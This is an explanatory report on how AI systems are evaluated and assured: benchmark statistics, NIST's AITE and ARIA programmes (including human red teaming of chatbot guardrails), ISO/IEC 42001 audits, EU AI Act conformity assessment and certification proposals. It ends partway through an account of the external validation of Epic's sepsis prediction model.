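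NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, issued its own guidance on automated evaluations in July. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it, run a sound test and still have to work out what the score means.

NIST addresses part of that question in NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. According to NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, evaluators usually publish one accuracy figure without saying whether it is benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions.

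The difference shows up in the margin of error. Suppose an evaluator puts n questions to a model, K times each, and let p be the model's chance of getting a particular question right. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p over those n questions, and generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population. The share of correct answers is a reasonable estimate of both. In the simplest case, where the n questions are a random sample from the population, the standard errors are:

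- for benchmark accuracy, √(W / nK)
- for generalized accuracy, √(B / n + W / nK)

W is the variance within questions, which arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. B is the variance of p between questions. It matters only for generalized accuracy, where another sample of questions might have been easier or harder.

Take a chatbot that always answers 300 of 400 questions correctly and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its accuracy is 87.5%, W is 0.0625 and B is about 0.047. The 95% margins of error are then:

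| Attempts per question | Margin for these 400 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.5 points | ±3.2 points |
| 10 | ±0.8 points | ±2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.1 points |

With enough attempts, the evaluator can learn exactly how the chatbot does on these 400 questions. But the margin of error for similar questions can't fall below 2.1 points unless the evaluator adds more questions.

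NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the evidence shows that one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but a buyer with other questions has little reason to prefer that model. NIST also found that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of n, gives valid margins of error for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

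Even generalized accuracy only covers questions like those in the benchmark. The benefits chatbot's 97% may be a good estimate of its accuracy on another 5,000 questions written by the same lawyers, but no formula can turn that figure into an estimate of its accuracy on claimants' questions.

### What an average leaves out

NIST recommends that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its basic form, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and links them to the chance of a correct answer:

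log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Because the method draws information about each question from all the models' answers, it can often give narrower margins of error than plain averages. This requires more assumptions about the data, and if they are wrong, the margins may be wrong too. Evaluators should disclose these assumptions, some of which they can check.

NIST tried the method on the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The chemistry questions were the hardest for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for people and models, or the labels were poor. When a developer reports success on "expert-level" questions, that label may therefore reflect the writers' judgment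 and be a poor guide to how hard the questions are for a model.

Two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, show that similar average scores can conceal different patterns of performance. A group of models scored roughly 83% both at answering questions about simple tables and at judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logical arguments, the models answered the same table question more consistently across attempts, but their performance varied more from question to question.

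When a model makes errors on the same questions every time, testers can find those questions and warn users about them. When its answers change, a correct reply in March is weaker evidence of a correct reply to the same question in April. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to NIST's benchmark guidance. Reliability matters a great deal for agents because one inconsistent step can spoil a long task.

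A useful report on the 400-question chatbot test would therefore state the chatbot's version, how the office chose the questions and how many times the chatbot attempted each one. It might report that the chatbot was correct 87.5% of the time, give or take 0.8 points for these questions and 2.3 points for similar ones. It would also explain what counts as similar, and whether the errors were spread evenly or came from the same questions each time.

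### Testing on withheld data

Anyone can read a public benchmark, so its questions may end up in a model's training data. NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to avoid this problem. NIST acts as a neutral third party between data providers and model providers (NIST, 2026). Data providers give NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit their models, and NIST tests them on the withheld data.

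A hospital or a benefits office could in principle learn how leading models perform on its own records without publishing those records. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's scores and measures of uncertainty.

AITE began with three tests and one example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a test on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures) with 641 trials, one on checking variants in human genomes with 10,000, and one on recognising public safety emergencies in images with 3,000. The emergency test uses a detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms into a single number. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency, and changing that decision can change which of two models ranks higher.

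Withholding test data makes a score more believable, but a score on one hidden dataset only measures performance on data of that kind. NIST tells readers of its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes that some generalisation will be possible once there are many datasets. Hidden data may also offer less protection after repeated submissions. A company that submits 50 slightly different models and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for luck on the hidden data, even though it never saw them.

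### How the ARIA pilot worked

In AITE and in ordinary benchmarks, software scores a model's output. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) adds people, both as users and as judges. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on its pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots, each submitted for one or more of three scenarios:

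- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for privileged content such as private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner: it suggests meals that fit a person's diet and preferences. This stands in for the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias.
- Pathfinder: it helps to plan a trip. The risk here is that an application will confidently state something false.

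Using TV plots as stand-ins lets NIST test for leaks without exposing anyone's private data. But the TV scenario alone doesn't show that an application would protect medical records. A model has probably learned the plots of popular series in training, since they are all over the internet. Medical records would usually reach it through a connected database, so an application might handle one safely and not the other.

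NIST tested the applications in three ways. According to its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress the applications, and field testing to investigate how people normally use AI.

Model testing used three fixed prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One prompt was a question about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a person with coeliac disease. For red teaming, NIST (2025) told human testers to break the applications' guardrails, for example by getting a trip planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people looked for information they might really want, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

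A guardrail in ARIA requires an application both to withhold prohibited information and to give out permitted information. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss anything would violate its guardrail, even though it would never reveal a spoiler.

Seven annotators then judged the conversations, making 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. They assessed, for example, whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail and whether its information was up to date. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, the process included training, feedback and calibration, in which annotators align their judgements with each other.

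The annotators' counts of guardrail violations show why calibration is needed. Before calibration, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, so 29% of the definite answers reported a violation, and they could not tell in another 111 cases. The calibrated results have 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a violation rate of 18%, with no undecided cases. Calibration may not account for the whole drop, because the calibrated set is much smaller and may cover a different mix of dialogues.

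### From answers to a CoRIx score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires using the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converts every answer to a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and arranges the scores as a tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, each higher level summarises the one below, and the overall score is at the top. NIST's slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, emphasise that the output is the whole tree and that its designers can choose how each point summarises those below it. NIST planned for CoRIx to cover all seven trustworthiness characteristics, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability.

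NIST published example results for three applications. Application A ran on a proprietary language model, B on an open-source one and C on an open-source model that its developer had trained further.

| Test and source of answers | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
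| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming, combined** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing, combined** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because they describe different applications doing different tasks, so the numbers do not show that A is a better product than C.

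Application A shows how the calculation works. Annotators judged its replies to the fixed prompts on five items, with scores of 0.0, 0.0, 3.00, 0.0 and 0.62. The mean, 0.72, is also the score for fixed prompts because no users took part. In red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the testers' was 2.24, for a mean of 2.88. In field testing, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the users' was 1.67, for a mean of 2.36. The overall score is the largest of the three, 2.88.

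Greenberg and colleagues, who include members of the ARIA team, describe the same trees and confirm the method. NIST took the maximum at the top of the tree and the mean below it, and used the median at some points in field testing. The published figures match this method if NIST used the median only to combine the users' answers to different questions.

### What the maximum implies

Taking the maximum is cautious because an application that does badly in one kind of test cannot make up for it in the others. This makes sense if a serious weakness anywhere is a reason not to use the product. An average would have given A 1.99, B 3.38 and C 4.16, making C's very poor result on the fixed prompts look moderate.

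NIST applied this caution only at the top of the tree. Below that, it averaged the scores, so good results could offset bad ones. Application A's worst single item, superfluous information in field testing, scored 7.41. That would have been A's overall score, instead of 2.88, if NIST had taken the maximum at every level. The same answers can therefore produce an overall score of 1.99, 2.88 or 7.41, depending only on how the scores are combined. Like the definition of a correct answer, the method for combining scores is best chosen before anyone sees the results.

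Taking the maximum also discards most of the evidence. Application C's field testing score could have been 6.29 instead of 2.80 without changing its overall score, even though users would have had a far worse experience.

Random error is another problem, because the highest of several scores tends to be one that error has pushed up. Suppose an application's true score is 3 in all three kinds of test, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three would average about 3.85. A fourth kind of test would raise that average further, so an organisation that tests more thoroughly would tend to get a worse score. The bias shrinks as samples grow, but the ARIA samples were small.

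This matters most for Application C, whose 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between that result and the users' favourable 2.03 in field testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

The tree also gives annotators' scores for the field conversations, which users' leniency cannot affect. On the five items that annotators used in both tests, C averages 6.30 for the fixed prompts and 2.84 in the field. For basic functionality, the scores are 9.00 and 1.88. Most of the gap therefore cannot be due to users missing faults, and the prompts themselves look like a more probable cause.

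Several of the eight prompts read like parts of a conversation. One begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and another asks whether there shouldn't be cheese in the ingredients. If the application received each prompt separately, it had no earlier recipe to refer to. A developer could easily check this by running the eight prompts again as one conversation. Until then, the 6.30 justifies investigating Application C but is only weak grounds for rejecting it.

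### Where annotators and users disagreed

In field testing, annotators found more risk than users did for Applications A and C, and less for B. One reason is that users can't judge some faults. For Application C, users' answers on accuracy came to 2.03, while annotators scored out-of-date information at 5.12. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe usually doesn't check whether the advice is current and may be satisfied with a wrong answer, so user satisfaction is poor evidence for claims about accuracy.

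Application B's users answered at the midpoint of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which gave a risk score of 5.00 on each. Their answers on whether it had revealed spoilers gave a score of 0.0, the best possible. They seem to have found that the chatbot withheld spoilers but was otherwise not very useful. Annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations in the same test. The two results are compatible because annotators could also count withholding permitted information as a violation, while the only violations the questionnaire asked users about were spoilers.

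The overall score does not reflect this. Users' scores on the five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0, with a median of 5.00. The median was not affected by how low the score on spoilers was, although the purpose of the scenario was to avoid spoilers. If the mean of 3.33 had been used instead, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the overall score would have been the red-teaming score of 3.55.

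Averaging annotators' and users' scores makes sense if both groups are assessing the same thing, but in the pilot they often answered different questions. NIST matched the annotation and questionnaire items to the concept of validity only after testing ended. In future, it intends to do this while designing the tests, so that the two sets of questions correspond. Until they do, the separate scores are more informative than their average.

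### How much weight the results can bear

The pilot version of CoRIx drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Even if all 19 field testers had tried the same application and about half had disliked it, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 22 percentage points either way. The scores were published without margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the trees to describe each application and advise against ranking the applications. They are looking into bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times from random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

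Some of the items may not have measured the applications at all. For superfluous information, annotators' scores in red teaming were 4.69 for all three applications, and in field testing they were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Chatbots built for three different tasks would be unlikely to match so closely by chance. Two people made all 65 annotations about content, the category that includes this item. Whatever the cause, an item that hardly varies cannot distinguish a focused chatbot from a rambling one, yet this one raised the annotators' field score for Application A from 2.34 to 3.06.

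CoRIx also has no pass mark. Greenberg and colleagues call Application A's score of 2.88 low and B's 4.29 and C's 6.30 moderate, but NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* states that NIST does not define measurement thresholds. The *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification or oversight. The developer of Application A could truthfully report its score but could not claim that NIST had found the product trustworthy.

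The detail lower in the tree is probably the most useful part of the results for a developer, because it pointed to fixable faults such as unnatural dialogue and broken guardrails. Organisations that want to try the approach on their own products can use the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published in September 2026 to set out the components of such an evaluation.

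## ISO certificates and the EU AI Act

An organisation that follows the AI RMF largely judges its own work, and NIST does not certify AI systems. A company that wants outside confirmation can pay for an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but the auditors examine how the organisation works rather than the AI system itself. In the European Union, the AI Act will also require a conformity assessment for every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale or into use. This assessment requires evidence about the system, but in most cases the company that made the system assesses that evidence.

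### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for governing AI. According to Schellman, a firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, the standard consists of mandatory clauses 4 to 10 and an annex of controls, and follows the same "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle as other ISO management standards. One control is to define how the organisation will verify and validate its AI systems. An organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need, and lists its choices, with reasons, in a "statement of applicability".

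Auditors also work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, gives the clauses of both.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study documents on the design of the management system and decide whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they evaluate whether the client has put the system into practice effectively, and confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, observe work and read records. They see only a sample, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires their report to include a disclaimer about this. The certifier normally returns for a surveillance audit in each of the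 next two years and for a recertification audit in the third.

Suppose the supplier of the benefits chatbot applies for a certificate. The supplier's procedure is to run the lawyers' 500 questions before each release, with a pass mark of 95%. The auditors pick three releases, find a signed test report for each and interview the engineer who ran the tests. The supplier passes this part of the audit because it followed its procedure, even though the chatbot gets 29% of claimants' messages wrong.

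A good auditor might notice the problem, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to check that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the controls it needs. The auditor could then ask why the assessment never considered how claimants write. But the audit rules don't require anyone to type a claimant's message into the chatbot and grade the reply.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

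A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". These rules address a conflict of interest, since a consultant who had designed a client's procedures would be reluctant to fail them. The client still chooses the certifier and pays for the audit.

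The NABCB checklist requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year's experience with AI. One year isn't much for judging whether a test measures the right thing, although the team as a whole must have the skills to cover the systems in scope. Team leaders normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Three information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, because few people had audited AI management systems when the standard came out.

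Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without this information, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise it proceeds, so an organisation can get a certificate without showing the auditors its code or data.

The certifier must also ensure that the certificate's scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This should stop a company from certifying a harmless internal tool and leaving out the team that builds its main product. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability and make clear that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

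Sensiba's *Certificate of Registration* (2026), issued to the software company ShareVault, is a typical example. It covers the management systems that safeguard the ShareVault application and the processes to develop, operate, maintain and govern its AI capabilities, for the company's offices in Los Gatos, California. The certificate runs from 29 January 2026 to 28 January 2029. It contains no test results and names no AI model or feature. The small print states that it "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified. A buyer who wants to know which controls ShareVault chose would have to ask for the statement of applicability.

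### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, issued by Schellman, on 13 January 2025. Anthropic described it as independent validation that it had implemented a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". This is a claim about the organisation, and an audit of its management system can support it.

Anthropic then listed the key elements of the framework, including "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has arrangements for testing and monitoring, but it does not mean that the auditors confirmed that Claude behaves as intended. Readers have to look for the test results in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models.

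Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification seems to be current. A help page about the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface, lists it among the credentials Anthropic maintains. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register also has an entry for Anthropic that was created or renewed on 21 October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). If the certificate has the usual three-year term, it will expire around January 2028.

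None of these three pages gives the certificate's scope. Anthropic has a separate help page for consumer products, so the certificate may not cover everything the company sells. Anthropic provides the certificate through its Trust Center. A buyer could also ask Schellman, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to disclose the scope and status of a client's certification on request, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

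Anthropic was certified before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the first audit could not use the final version of its rules. The company has released several new models since then. A certificate for the management system can remain valid after such releases because it doesn't cover a particular model, whereas a test report for an older model would be of little use to someone buying a newer one.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

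The AI Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. The first, listed in Annex III, covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, when an outside body must assess the product.

If the benefits office were in the EU, its chatbot would probably not be high-risk, because it answers questions and staff decide every claim. But if the office also ordered software to assess whether applicants are eligible for housing benefit, that use would fall under Annex III. The software's developer, which the Act calls the provider, would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

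Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

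NIST's framework has no equivalent of this last rule. Under the Act, the provider of the eligibility software would have to set a limit before testing, such as wrongly rejecting at most 1% of eligible applicants. It couldn't look at a result of 3% and then decide that was good enough. However, the Act lets the provider choose the threshold, and a lenient provider could start with 5%.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, cope as far as possible with errors and faults, and resist attacks such as the poisoning of its training data. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use, so the benefits office could at least check those levels against its own cases.

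The provider keeps its evidence in a technical file. Annex IV sets out the contents, and the parts on testing include:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data used
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and for potentially discriminatory impacts
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
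- the expected overall accuracy for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system
- the cybersecurity measures
- the plan for monitoring performance after release

The file also describes the system's design, training data, human oversight and risk management process, so it contains both process evidence and behaviour evidence. The figures for each group could reveal a gap like the one between disabled claimants and everyone else in the chatbot example. But the provider keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it. Claimants whom the software rejects would have no general right to read the test reports.

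### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets out who decides whether the system meets these requirements. For seven of the eight Annex III areas, including essential services, the provider decides. It checks its quality management system, examines the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the file. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. For the eligibility software, the marking would record only the provider's own conclusion, though the benefits office might take it as a sign of outside approval.

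Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. The provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where they exist, official common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and can access the training and test data where relevant. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, which is the clearest case in either scheme of an outsider measuring what a system does.

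For AI in regulated products, the assessment is part of the product's existing procedure. All high-risk systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment gave providers of Annex III systems another 16 months but left their obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI have applied since 2 August 2026, so an EU version of the chatbot would already have to identify itself.

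### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act refers to "appropriate" accuracy without defining it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts them. The Commission then reviews the substance of each standard and, if the text accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

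A provider that follows such a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Authorities must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must describe in its technical file how else it met the requirements.

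The first standard to reach this point was EN 18286, on quality management systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed EN 18286 as published in July and the other standards below as still under development:

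| Standard | Subject | Related part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Article 17 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Articles 10 and 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Drafts |
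| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Article 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate. Nor does it allow providers of biometric systems to assess their own systems, because for that they need standards covering the requirements on the system itself. If those standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued common specifications, these providers will have to use a notified body.

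Neither the Act nor its one harmonised standard, which covers quality management, sets a minimum accuracy figure. A single figure would not suit a quality management standard, which has to apply to both exam-marking software and face recognition. The draft standards on bias, computer vision and cybersecurity are more likely to include one, but they can change before publication. Luxembourg's list of major drafts includes no general standard on accuracy and robustness, though it shows only about half of the 35 that the committee was working on. For now, providers have to choose their own thresholds and defend them.

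The standards are late, and a timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline for adopting them moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work by skipping the final formal vote on any draft that had a positive result in the earlier consultation. Comments from the consultation would wait for the next version of the standard, so the first version could be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The process has also been criticised for secrecy, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards.

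### The objection that both schemes reward paperwork

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing schemes mostly check whether an organisation has the right processes. The paper compares ten governance instruments and rates both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's high-risk rules as "strong" on assurance. It rates the AI Act "partial" and ISO/IEC 42001 "none" on impact. A company could comply with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI RMF and still sell a product with no measurable benefit to anyone. The ratings are the group's own judgments, and the paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, argues for the kind of certification the paper proposes.

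The objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001 if people treat the certificate as evidence about a product. It applies less to the AI Act, which requires signed test reports, accuracy figures for particular groups and thresholds fixed in advance. The Act's main weakness is that most providers will assess this evidence themselves. Neither scheme requires evidence that the system leaves people better off. The eligibility software could meet its accuracy threshold and pass its conformity assessment even if it was no better than the caseworkers it replaced.

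Defenders of management-system audits can reply that auditors can check repeatable processes but cannot retest every model a company sells. Test results would also go out of date with the next release, while a sound testing procedure would still apply. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) rely on the "widely accepted premise" that the way an organisation designs and governs a system shapes how it later behaves, but they acknowledge that testing this rigorously would take long-term studies in several fields.

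This is a good reason to audit processes, but a certificate still isn't evidence of behaviour. To show that certification improves behaviour, researchers would have to run the same tests on similar products from certified and uncertified companies. The argument also works best when procedures are mature. In *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a NIST official calls governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents, and notes that no consensus standards for agents exist yet. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedure for testing agents, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the procedure is good.

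### A trial of third-party assurance on two systems

Kim and colleagues designed a framework for outsiders to assess the process behind an AI system and its outcome. An assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to users, collects data, code and test results, and grades each stage of the project on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor grades the process and the outcome separately, so a careful team can still get a poor grade for a system that doesn't work.

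The researchers tried it on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already withdrawn it. The other helped to allocate housing assistance, and a public agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed 11 people for one to two hours each, four about the first system and seven about the second.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test could have missed. The company had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to get concrete information. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew, and three successive teams had worked on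 the housing system.

These findings support looking at processes, since even a perfectly accurate tagging tool would have wasted money if nobody wanted it. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trial did not test the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing. They had used the first system to help design the grading scale, so that system is a weak test of the scale. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

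The researchers also interviewed six experts in auditing and governance, who generally expected the framework to be usable. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues concluded that companies currently lack the incentives to do so.

### Proposals to certify measured performance

Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain this lack of incentive with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, so a company that spends money on safety can't charge more for it. Publishing test results voluntarily may hurt an honest company, because it gives critics and competitors a list of the product's weaknesses while a less careful rival publishes nothing.

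They propose independent certificates, in several tiers, for AI systems in use. The lowest tier would require evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, verified by an outsider. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the system benefits people. The proposal is based on LEED, the rating scheme for green buildings, which has four levels of certification and does not require perfection on every criterion.

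A certifier could repeat the caseworkers' test of the benefits chatbot with 400 new messages and independent graders. The certificate would list the chatbot's version, the date, the share of correct replies and the margin of error. It would lapse when the supplier replaced the model. The benefits office would learn much more from this certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the supplier would have to pay for a new test after every major update.

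The higher tiers would be harder to set up. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that there is no mature, widely adopted set of measures for the benefits of AI systems. They also do not propose specific tests or pass marks, and they leave the thresholds for each tier to future revisions.

Companies may not seek such certificates unless buyers demand them. The paper cites SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect customer data, which spread after large customers began requiring it of their suppliers. Public bodies like the benefits office could do the same for AI by writing performance tests into their contracts.

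Connecticut is trying another route, a pilot programme in which independent verification organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. Its governor signed the law creating the programme in June 2026. The choice of objectives will affect how much the pilot shows about the systems' behaviour, because a company can meet a governance objective with process records alone.

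## A hospital sepsis model tested by outsiders

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of it. The model did much worse in their test than in Epic's.

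This kind of test is called an external validation. Someone other than the developer tests the model on people from outside the setting where it was built. Researchers still compare their results with Michigan's, and explaining why Michigan's results differed so much from Epic's took several more years of work.

### What Epic reported

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The model uses data in the health record to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the minimum score that triggers an alert.

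Epic's documentation, and data it had reported with researchers from other health systems, put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If S₁ is the first patient's score and S₀ the second's, then:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

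For example, two patients with sepsis might score 12 and 4, and three without sepsis might score 2, 5 and 8. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in four of those pairs, three for the patient who scored 12 and one for the patient who scored 4, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

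AUC does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it also means a nurse can't use it to work out how many alerts will be right. Calculating AUC also requires one score per patient, while the model produces dozens. Researchers usually take the highest, so they have to decide how far into the stay to include scores.

### The Michigan study

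In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

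The AUC was 0.63. The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
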